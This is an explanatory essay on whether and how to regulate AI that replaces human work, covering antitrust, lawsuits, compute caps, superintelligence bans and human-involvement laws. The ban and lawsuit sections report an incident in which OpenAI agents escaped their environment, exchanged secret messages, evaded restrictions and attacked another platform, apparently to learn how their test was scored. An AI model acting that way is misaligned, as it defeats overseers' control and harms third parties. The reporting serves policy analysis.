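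The case for such a rule is stronger here than for private bookkeeping. If the agent missed a fraud, the state might have nobody left with the skill to discover it. Keeping a few auditors to check a sample of its decisions would also cost much less than keeping 800 bookkeepers.

| | Harm | Competition | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An injury, a rights violation or the risk of one | Market power, unfair competition or an agreement between rivals | Machines replace human work or decisions |
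| Evidence needed | A link between the system and the harm or risk | Higher prices, worse products, lower pay or excluded rivals | A fall in human work or decisions, and a link to machines |
| Burden of proof | Usually the injured person or regulator, though developers must document high-risk systems | Usually the authority or other claimant; under the COMPETE Act it can shift to the firm and back | No settled rule; a law could require the regulator to prove replacement or the firm to justify it |
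| Usual remedy | Compensation, correction, fines or withdrawal | Blocked mergers, break-ups, damages or orders to change conduct | Limits on AI, human requirements, taxes or retraining |
| Blind spot | Losses caused by safe, accurate products | Losses caused by fair competition | Harm from AI that replaces nobody |

Proving replacement can be as hard as proving harm. Even with payroll records for millions of workers, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not isolate AI's effect on jobs. Replacement is also harder to prove if an employer dismisses its bookkeepers and sends their work to a contractor that uses AI. It is easier to prove in the audit office, where 12 people used to make certain decisions and now nobody does.

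### Is redundancy just another harm?

Losing an income is a harm, so lawmakers could add job losses to the harms that AI law covers and might not need a separate basis for regulation.

Supporters of a separate basis can reply that redundancy is spread across society and no single product causes it. If the state removed one of the five bookkeeping agents, its customers would switch to the other four and the 800 bookkeepers would still be out of work. Each vendor could truthfully tell a court that those people would have lost their jobs even without its product. Curl and Rozenshtein note more generally that courts need an identifiable defendant, which some AI harms don't have.

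Rules on harm suggest starting with whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That principle doesn't help much here. If an AI agent that costs $10,000 a year can replace a bookkeeper paid $40,000, an office that keeps its bookkeeper spends $30,000 a year more than a rival that uses the agent, and could lose its clients. A vendor that withdrew its agent would lose its business to other vendors without saving any jobs.

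But harm-based law already deals with some problems that have many causes. No single car causes smog, yet governments limit emissions from all of them. In 1980, the California Supreme Court ruled in a case about DES, a drug that had injured the daughters of women who took it. The daughters often could not tell which company had made their mothers' pills, so the court let them recover damages from manufacturers according to market share. Having many causes is therefore not enough to make redundancy a separate basis for regulation.

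The law does not usually treat losing out to a competitor as a legal injury. In 1410, two schoolmasters in Gloucester, England, sued a rival whose new school had forced them to cut their fees. The judges gave them nothing, although they had lost money. If they had won, anyone who started a better business could have owed compensation to every competitor who lost customers. Treating job losses as a harm under AI law would therefore change what counts as a legal injury.

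Job losses also differ from pollution because they are hard to separate from the product's benefit. A filter can remove most of a car's pollution and leave the car useful. But clients buy a bookkeeping agent because it saves labour, so removing that effect would also remove at least some of the saving. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that the worst case for jobs might also be the best case for growth, because AI that can automate more work is more powerful.

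Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on what displaced workers do next. In the worked case, clients save $30,000 for each of the 800 bookkeepers, or $24 million a year. If all the bookkeepers find other jobs that pay $30,000, they lose $8 million in total, and clients could compensate them fully and still be better off. If none of them finds work, they lose $32 million, which is more than clients save. These figures leave out the value of fewer mistakes and more free time, but they suggest that the old rule against compensating people for losses from competition makes most sense when those people can find other work, and AGI could take that work too.

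In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin offer a way to extend harm-based regulation to society as a whole. They want governments to regulate AI as a technology, starting during research and development, as well as its individual uses. The possible future harms they list include unemployment, inequality, military uses and threats to democracy. They think AI could bring enormous benefits, but that these might reach only a few people without safeguards. They recommend precaution because nobody can know the costs and benefits in advance.

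A law based on their proposal could address redundancy without making it a separate basis for regulation. But much of their argument is about how hard it is to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If developers solved that problem, employers would trust AI with more work and replace more people. A regulator who could act only against unreliable AI would then have less power to intervene just as redundancy became more serious. The law would need to list replacement as a reason to act, whether or not it called replacement a harm.

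### Why more competition can speed up replacement

Competition between AI vendors makes it cheaper to replace people. A client who pays a bookkeeper $40,000 a year has no financial reason to buy an equally good AI agent for $45,000, but would save $30,000 if competition pushed the price down to $10,000. A government that breaks up an AI monopoly may therefore help clients but cause more workers to lose their jobs.

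Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competition between employers can also push them to automate too much. In their model, workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings on her wages, but when she spends less, all the firms in the industry lose sales.

Suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, a saving of $70. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs replace 30 per cent of their lost income. The spending lost for each automated task is

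ℓ = λ(1 − η)w = 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35

where λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products, η is the share of lost income they replace and w is the wage. If N equal firms share the market, the firm that automates the task bears only ℓ/N of this loss. With five firms, it loses $7 and its rivals lose the other $28.

Some tasks are harder to hand to AI than others. Suppose the extra cost of doing so rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. Each firm automates until that cost cancels out what it gains, so the share of tasks it automates is

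α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

where s is the $70 saving and k is the $100 cost for the hardest task.

| Number of firms | Lost sales that a firm bears per automated task | Share of tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35 | 35% |
| 2 | $17.50 | 52.5% |
| 5 | $7 | 63% |
| Very many | Almost nothing | About 70% |

The firms' combined profits are highest when they automate 35 per cent of tasks, which is what a monopolist would choose. Five competing firms automate 63 per cent, which leaves both workers and owners worse off. Every firm can foresee this, but one that holds back alone gives up savings and still loses sales because of its rivals' layoffs.

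The model assumes that displaced workers were important customers of the firms that replaced them. Bookkeepers buy very little bookkeeping, so this effect would barely matter in the worked case. It would matter more if many industries replaced workers at once, and would disappear if displaced workers quickly found jobs that paid as well. The basic version also assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the problem remains when they relax this assumption. Monopoly would still be a poor solution, because a monopolist could overcharge customers and underpay the remaining workers.

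The firms in the model would all gain if they agreed to automate less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect this agreement to fail, because each firm would profit by breaking it. Competition law could also forbid such an agreement.

AI companies already face this legal problem over safety. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow AI development together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They argue that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, but they don't object to each company slowing down on its own. Amodei had himself written that coordinating the pace would need an antitrust waiver, according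 to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents the opposing view that companies may not need an exemption, because existing law can recognise genuine safety cooperation.

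An agreement to protect jobs would probably be even harder to defend. Customers can benefit from safer AI, but an agreement to keep human bookkeepers would raise customers' bills to benefit the bookkeepers. Even safety is not always a sufficient defence. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. If the public wants employers to automate less, a legislature will therefore probably have to set the limit.

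### The lawsuit to halt frontier AI

Campaigners are also trying to stop AI development with a law that doesn't mention AI. On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

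The nonprofits are using California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Despite the law's name, claimants don't have to prove that a company has market power or has harmed a competitor. The nonprofits allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as their computer systems.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a protected environment and hacked another company's platform. It also quotes warnings from leaders of the companies being sued, including Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*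 (2026), developing AGI or superintelligence is among the practices the nonprofits call unlawful. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 13 November.

If the nonprofits won, they might also protect jobs, because the companies could not release the systems most likely to replace people across the economy. But their case rests mainly on catastrophic harm. If the companies later convinced the judge that their systems were safe, the halt would lose its main reason, even if those systems could do everyone's work. Stopping new models also would not necessarily remove the bookkeeping agents already on sale.

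Dismissed bookkeepers would struggle to use the same law. Private claimants must show they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work, and bookkeepers could point to lost wages. But the bookkeepers would also have to show that selling an accurate agent is unlawful or unfair. "Unfair" is a broad word, and some California courts weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness. Under that test, the vendors could reply that their agents have reduced mistakes and prices.

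### Is general law enough?

In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson argues that lawmakers tend to panic about inventions, from the printing press to video games, and then pass laws that do more harm than good. He thinks courts can usually handle new technology by adapting existing general rules on injury, contracts, property, due process and crime case by case. He says legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general".

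One of his reasons is that new rules often protect the companies they are meant to restrain. For example, when Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky withdrew from the state. A redundancy-based law could have the same effect. Suppose each vendor had to spend $1 million on a study of its agent's effect on jobs. A vendor with 100,000 customers would pay $10 per customer, while a newcomer with 500 would pay $2,000. The law might leave clients with a monopoly without saving the bookkeepers' jobs.

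Dickinson also doubts that lawmakers can know enough to write good rules for a fast-moving technology, or that agencies can update them in time. This is a serious problem for any law that bars AI from listed occupations, but less so for a rule that applies whenever an employer replaces a large part of its staff, whatever machine it uses. Such a rule could satisfy his preference for general laws, though he might still object to its cost.

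His historical examples are less persuasive about redundancy. People who feared novels, comics and video games mostly worried about bad influences, and many of those fears were exaggerated. But machines have eliminated many occupations, and the displaced workers usually found others. Whether courts can manage without new laws therefore depends partly on whether workers displaced by AI will also find other occupations.

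Courts also need a case they can decide before they can adapt general law. If an AI system injures a patient or breaks a contract, a judge can apply an existing principle. But a bookkeeper who loses her job to a good product normally has no claim against its maker, so judges have little opportunity to develop a remedy, however many people are in her position. Citizens might do better in the audit office example, because they could demand an explanation under due process rules. But a judge who ordered the state to explain its agent's decisions would still need to find an official who understood them.

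## Should AI that could replace people across the board be banned or capped?

The risk that people might lose control of superintelligence is a stronger reason for governments to ban it than the risk that it would leave people without work. AI could replace most workers long before it became superintelligent, since employers only need it to be good enough and cheaper. The redundancy argument better supports a cap on AGI, because AGI could also take the jobs displaced workers might otherwise move to. But most current proposals would still let narrower software replace workers such as bookkeepers.

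### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) sets out a detailed plan for such a cap. He wants governments to stop companies from building AGI and superintelligence but let them keep building less powerful AI. He thinks companies are racing towards AGI mainly to replace workers and so capture part of the world's $100 trillion annual output.

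Aguirre defines AGI by three properties. Autonomy is the ability to act without supervision, generality is the range of tasks a system can do or learn, and intelligence is its skill at them. Many systems have one or two of these. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins at an expert level but does nothing else. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could discuss almost any subject but needed a person to direct it.

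People combine all three properties, so an employer can give someone a vague goal and let them work out the rest. Aguirre argues that a machine with all three could replace people wholesale. He cites modelling by Korinek and others in which wages rise as machines take over parts of jobs, then collapse once machines take over too much. If governments halt automation before that point, he writes, "we get the productivity without the vanished human wages". That would be an excellent result, but nobody knows where the point is, and it may differ between occupations.

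Besides redundancy, he fears war, disasters and AI that nobody can control. But he thinks many of the dangers would remain even if AI reliably did what its owners wanted, because a few companies could absorb most economic activity.

### Limits on computing power

Aguirre's firmest limits are on computing power, measured in operations (single additions or multiplications). He would ban any AI system that took more than 10²⁷ operations to create, roughly 50 times the 2 × 10²⁵ or so used for GPT-4. No system had exceeded that cap when he wrote in March 2025. He would also ban running any system at more than 10²⁰ operations a second, to stop AI from thinking far faster than people can follow. Companies would have to report their computing once it reached 10²⁵ operations in training or 10¹⁸ a second in use.

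Companies often train a small model on the output of a large one, a process known as distillation. Aguirre's accounting rules include the computing behind both models, so a company could not use a forbidden model to produce a small one that seemed to comply.

Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the limits because so few companies make AI chips. One firm, ASML, builds the machines that etch them, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of them. Chips could carry a lock that allows only a set amount of computing before the owner needs new permission. Their response times could also be used to verify their location. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers a message within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 kilometres of the sender. Aguirre would begin with American rules, then set up an international agency that could lower or raise the caps.

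Systems below the caps would face rules that depend on how many of the three properties they have. Developers of the more powerful ones would need a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. For accounting software, the rules might work like this:

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| A simple assistant, weak in all three properties | No requirements | No requirements |
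| An expert program that only sorts receipts | No requirements | Possibly a safety case, depending on the risk |
| An expert agent that keeps accounts on its own but does nothing else | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| An expert agent that can do any office job on its own | An approved safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees limits on major harm, and an off switch nobody can remove |
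| Any system above either computing cap | Forbidden | Forbidden |

An agent that only keeps accounts could still replace a bookkeeper, provided its developer showed that it was safe. Aguirre accepts this, and expects "huge labor displacement" over a period of years even if AGI is kept off the market. He recommends a basic income or a share of assets for everyone.

The limit on running speed would not protect many jobs either, because it applies to each system separately. The original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second to write at the speed of human thought. One system at the cap could run more than 30,000 copies of GPT-4 at that speed, and Aguirre's proposal does not limit how many systems companies may run.

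Better methods would also weaken the training cap. Aguirre cites research showing that the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If this held for the most capable systems, a system that takes 10²⁸ operations to train today could be trained under the cap in about two and a half years. He concedes that a computing limit might then be useful only briefly, and that governments would have to lower it or regulate capabilities directly.

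### Liability and tools

Aguirre also wants to make AGI legally risky for its developers. Suppose an AI agent moves a client's savings into a fraudulent scheme. Under ordinary rules, the client usually has to show that the developer was careless. Aguirre would impose strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, so the client would only have to show that the agent caused the loss. Liability would also be joint and several, so the client could recover the whole sum from either the developer or the company that hosts the model. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and the worst cases could lead to criminal penalties.

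A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, that it used much less computing than the caps allow, or that it was reliably safe. Aguirre hopes this would steer companies away from AGI before slower forms of regulation arrived.

These rules would not directly help a bookkeeper who lost her job to an accurate AI agent, because the law does not treat her loss as an injury. They would protect her only if they discouraged companies from building a system that could also do her next job.

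Aguirre recommends building "Tool AI" instead of AGI. It includes narrow systems that outperform experts, general systems at about human level, and "oracles" that answer questions but take no action. Developers could combine these into larger systems whose workings people can monitor. A narrow tool can do a lot with little computing. AlphaFold, for example, used about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4.

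It may be difficult to keep an AI system limited to being a tool. Aguirre admits that improving one of the three properties tends to improve the others. A system that answers accounting questions becomes a bookkeeping agent once somebody writes a program that feeds it invoices and acts on its answers. Tools can also make other people redundant while a person remains in charge, for example if one accountant with good tools can do the work of ten.

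### What the Statement on Superintelligence demands

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, has more than 71,000 signatures. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence at least until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably.

The introduction lists human economic obsolescence among the concerns about superintelligence, but the demand does not mention it. Scientists could agree that a system was safe and controllable even if it left everyone without work. Redundancy could count for more under the condition of public support, because voters could reject a safe system if they wanted to remain useful. The text does not specify how governments should measure that support, and a referendum might give a different result from an opinion poll.

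The prohibition would probably come too late to prevent labour redundancy. An AI that matched the average worker in every office job, at a tenth of the cost, would fall far short of superintelligence but could still replace most office workers.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a ban on artificial superintelligence on 3 September 2026 and introduced it as a bill on 23 September (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The full text is public as S. 5493. The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that British lawmakers have a bill with a similar aim.

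Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced their bill. Their original summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to ban AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. That is close to many definitions of AGI. OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. The ban could therefore have covered a product already on sale.

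Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill as introduced would permanently ban AI that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. It would also permanently ban AI that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

A separate, temporary pause would apply to AI systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. That threshold is a hundredth of Aguirre's cap and about half of what GPT-4 used. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public release.

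People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors also announced a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving the company.

Sanders and Casar defend the bill almost entirely on safety grounds. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, does not mention jobs. Its main example is the July 2026 incident that the nonprofits also cite in their lawsuit against AI companies. More than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet without permission, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to evade the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios identifies this as the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, investigated in August and found that about 700 agents had joined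 the attack, mostly, it seems, to learn how OpenAI was scoring their test.

The break-in is good evidence that a leading developer could not control its agents, and it supports a pause until developers can control theirs. But it has very little bearing on redundancy, because the agents were trying to do well in a test and did not replace anyone.

The safety argument also supports a temporary ban better than a permanent one. If developers could one day prove that a superintelligent system would always obey people, the lesson of the break-in would no longer apply, but a permanent ban would remain. Supporters of a permanent ban would need another reason for it, such as the loss of human work or influence. The bill mentions disempowerment, but only as something an AI might plan and carry out, which would not cover people gradually losing influence because nobody needed them.

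### The moratorium on data centres

Six months earlier, Sanders had introduced a bill that relies much more on redundancy. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, opens with ten warnings about AI, most of them quotations from business leaders. Six are about AI replacing workers. Elon Musk predicts that AI and robots will replace all jobs, and Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, expects half of US white-collar jobs to disappear within a decade. These are forecasts, several of them from people who sell AI, and the bill cites no employment data. The other four warnings include Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

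The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. It covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have either liquid cooling or very high power per server rack. Neighbouring buildings under the same owner count as one site, so a company could not avoid the limit by splitting a data centre into smaller ones.

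The moratorium would end only when Congress passed laws that expressly lifted it and met certain conditions. The laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, protect electricity customers and the environment, let local communities reject data centres, and share AI companies' wealth with the public. They would also have to include policies "to prevent job displacement due to artificial intelligence".

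That last condition is an unusually pure case of redundancy-based regulation, since safe AI from competing companies would not be enough to satisfy it. But the bill does not define job displacement. If 800 bookkeepers lose their jobs to AI and all of them find other work, some people would say that AI had displaced 800 workers, and others would say none. Read strictly, the condition would rule out most automation. Congress could also accept a retraining programme as meeting the condition, or repeal the moratorium, because one Congress cannot bind the next.

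The bill sets no fines or prison terms. The Secretary of Energy could inspect sites, demand documents and make future permits depend on compliance. The United States would also stop exporting chips for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. *Section by Section*, a summary of the bill, specifies that these laws would have to protect workers and guard against existential risks.

The moratorium is an imprecise way to protect jobs. It would delay a data centre meant for medical research as well as one meant for bookkeeping agents. Existing centres could keep operating, and better software would let them do more. If the computing needed for a task fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, they could do about six times as much work after two years.

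### Choosing a trigger

The proposals use different triggers, which matter as much as the penalties. A law can apply when a system uses a certain amount of computing power, reaches a certain level of ability compared with people, or has a certain effect on society, such as reducing employment.

| | Computing power | Ability compared with people | Effects on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ operations | The bill's ban on AI that beats people in most domains | The moratorium's condition on job displacement |
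| When officials can act | Before training | Once they can test the system | Once people have lost work |
| Evidence | Records from chips and data centres | Test results | Employment and pay records |
| Coverage of an agent that only keeps accounts | Only if its training took enough computing | None, because it does one kind of work | Full, if officials can link the job losses to AI |
| Main weakness | More efficient training | Disputes over tests and the people used for comparison | Action may come too late |

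Officials can measure how much computing an AI system uses fairly objectively, but that is a poor guide to job losses. Aguirre calls it a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A bookkeeping agent that uses little computing might replace thousands of people, while a huge weather model might replace almost nobody.

An AI's ability relative to people is closer to what matters, but it is hard to define. Suppose a regulator tests an AI on 100 tasks, and it beats the typical worker at 70 of them and the best expert at 20. Whether it beats people at "most tasks" depends on which people the regulator compares it with, and on whether an easy task that fills half the working day counts the same as a hard one that comes up once a year. Aguirre himself doubts that there is a single "human level", because people differ so much and AI is often far better than people at one thing and worse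 at another.

This trigger also ignores price. An agent that is slightly worse than most bookkeepers could still replace them if it were much cheaper.

A trigger based on effects would avoid these problems, because officials could measure jobs, pay or labour's share of income directly. But they would have to separate AI's effects from those of interest rates or a recession, which economists have not yet managed to do with confidence. They would also be acting after companies had reorganised around AI, and Aguirre warns that a widely used system is exceedingly difficult to withdraw.

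The most workable approach to redundancy would probably combine three measures. Governments could use computing power to decide which systems to examine, tests to decide which to restrict, and economic data to decide whether to tighten or loosen the limits. This would still require a reliable test of what AI can do.

### Measuring how far AI exceeds people

AI companies have begun to argue about such a test. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

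OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each word that actually comes next. For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If the model gives every correct word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing at random among four words each time. Raising that probability to one in two lowers the perplexity to 2, which means better prediction. Regulators could calculate perplexity at little expense and compare models using the same text.

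Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expected a perplexity limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. A bookkeeping agent could practise on thousands of sets of accounts and become much better at bookkeeping without getting better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its AI became able to do more jobs.

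Kaplan's objection is especially serious if the purpose is to prevent redundancy. To learn whether an agent can replace bookkeepers, a regulator would need to know how often it completes real accounts correctly, how much human checking it needs and what it costs. No single number is likely to measure all of this for every occupation. The OpenAI proposal is also a safety measure, so a company with adequate safeguards could pass every limit no matter how many people its AI replaced.

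### Would a ban catch today's AI?

A law meant for future AI may also outlaw present AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) focuses on the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's list of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The Act would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying an AI system with even one of these traits. They include the ability to deceive people, to help design weapons of mass destruction, to modify the system's own functions, and to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

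Sanders and Casar have themselves argued that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. Reason also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. It is debatable whether that counts as greatly accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no qualifier like "greatly". The leading companies would therefore probably break the law by keeping the models they already have. The criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations, which makes the vague wording more dangerous for developers.

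Supporters of the bill might reply that the law should cover today's most advanced systems, since some have already escaped control. But Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, so the sponsors need a clearer boundary. They could, for example, ban a system only if it let researchers achieve in one month what would otherwise take ten. In November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. A shorter bill would need the same kind of definition, since the present one mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

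Reason objects more generally that the ban punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Governments already restrict explosives and untested medicines before they cause harm, because people would die if governments waited. Casar similarly told reporters that letting companies choose their own level of risk "is not how this works in any other industry". This argument for precaution is stronger for catastrophes than for job losses, which usually happen gradually and leave governments time to respond. Precaution against redundancy makes more sense if people would lose the political power to respond later.

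Some critics of the ban accept much of the safety argument. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a response to the original announcement, Marcus (2026) supports a new AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps for years, might be necessary, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, also praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a more measured approach. A much milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams. Neither a pause for safety research nor voluntary guidelines would protect workers from being replaced once the agents were safe.

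### What people would give up

Superintelligence might cure diseases that people cannot, so a ban could lead to more deaths. Aguirre acknowledges that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but argues that narrow tools could provide most of the benefits by helping biologists and doctors work much faster. Casar also expects medical breakthroughs from the AI that his bill would still allow.

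Aguirre also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought the models of the GPT-4 era could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth even if nobody trained larger ones. If Webb is right, a cap would hold back growth less than its critics fear. But it would also prevent less redundancy than its supporters hope, because employers would have that time to find ways of replacing people with the AI they already had.

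How much delay people should accept depends on the reason for the ban. Suppose superintelligence would lead to treatments that save a million lives a year, and a ban delays them by ten years. If tools provide 80 per cent of the benefit in the meantime, the ban leads to two million deaths that the treatments would have prevented. Now suppose that building superintelligence immediately carries a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people, and that ten years of research would remove the danger. On average, waiting would save 80 million lives, far more than the two million lost to the delay.

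Without that danger, supporters of a ban would have to argue that keeping people economically useful was worth two million deaths. Few people would agree, particularly if a government could support those who lost their jobs. A threat to everyone's political power would be a stronger reason, but supporters would then have to show that nothing less harmful could protect it.

A government could try to exempt medical research from a cap. This would be simple for a program like AlphaFold, which cannot do accounting. It would be much harder for an AI scientist that could read any paper, plan experiments and manage a laboratory, because the same abilities would let it run an accountancy office. The government would have to allow the system but restrict the jobs it was used for.

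## Which laws already reserve jobs and decisions for people?

Many laws already require a person to do a job or make a decision, but very few exist to stop machines from replacing people. Lawmakers wrote most of them for safety or quality, or so that somebody would answer for mistakes. A few California laws do have that purpose. The clearest one bars AI from faculty posts at state universities, but doesn't require a university to employ any particular number of teachers. Brazil and China address replacement more directly, though neither forbids it.

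### Five kinds of human requirement

In *Human-by-Law*, Will Rinehart (2026) responds to Mark Zuckerberg's suggestion that everyone might one day have a superintelligent lawyer. Rinehart doubts this would help much while a human lawyer still has to file the documents in court. He divides legal requirements for human involvement into five kinds. For each kind, the table gives a real law and a hypothetical similar rule for bookkeeping.

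| What the law settles | Real example | A similar rule for bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | North Carolina's licence for surveyors | Only a licensed person may keep accounts |
| Who must be involved | Rhode Island's rule of one staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts | One bookkeeper for every three AI agents |
| Who decides | California's rule that only a clinician may refuse insurance cover for treatment as medically unnecessary | AI drafts the accounts and a person approves them |
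| Who controls the machine | The US rule that airliners must have two pilots | A bookkeeper stands by to take over from the agent |
| Who bears responsibility | The US rule that company chiefs must certify financial reports | A named partner signs the accounts and faces penalties if they are false |

Licensing laws exclude machines most completely, because a machine cannot qualify for a licence. About a fifth of American jobs require some formal certification. But states mostly wrote these rules to keep out unqualified people. In North Carolina, a federal court upheld a rule that stops drone operators from selling certain maps and models without a surveyor's licence. The rule protects surveyors from other people with better equipment.

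Staffing rules can tie the number of jobs to the number of machines. A Rhode Island grocer who runs nine self-checkouts has to staff three ordinary checkouts. If she wants to pay fewer cashiers, she can switch off six machines and would then have to staff only one.

Rules that hold a named person responsible protect very few jobs. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed US company must certify its financial reports, and either can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. The company could automate its whole accounts department and still comply, as long as those two people signed. The law does ensure that there is someone to punish, which is what Congress wanted after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

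Lawmakers are still passing laws that require human involvement in decisions. Rinehart counts seven states that did so in the past year for insurers' decisions about coverage or payment.

### California's laws on firing and layoffs

Between June and September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed five laws that reserve work or decisions for people, or require employers to report when AI has replaced workers. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, admits that they are also some of the only ones.

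| Law | What it forbids | What employers must newly disclose |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947, firing and discipline | Relying only on software, or using a result that no person can corroborate | That the decision rested mainly on software, and which of the employee's data it used if she asks |
| SB 951, mass layoffs | Nothing new | Which jobs and tasks AI is taking over, and what type of AI |
| SB 928, state university faculty | Giving a faculty post or a course to anything but a qualified person | Nothing |
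| AB 2148, public schools | Treating AI as a school employee or contractor | Nothing |
| AB 1979, clinical care | Letting AI perform a licensed clinical task independently, or direct unlicensed staff in one | Nothing about replacement |

Once SB 947 takes effect in July 2027, a warehouse whose software recommends dismissing a packer for scanning too few parcels must have a person corroborate that result before acting on it. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), the reviewer may consult managers' evaluations, the packer's work or interviews with witnesses, but may also rely only on the data behind the recommendation. If a faulty scanner caused the low count, the reviewer could read the same faulty records and confirm the mistake. The law does not require the reviewer to have any training, a minimum amount of time or independence from the manager.

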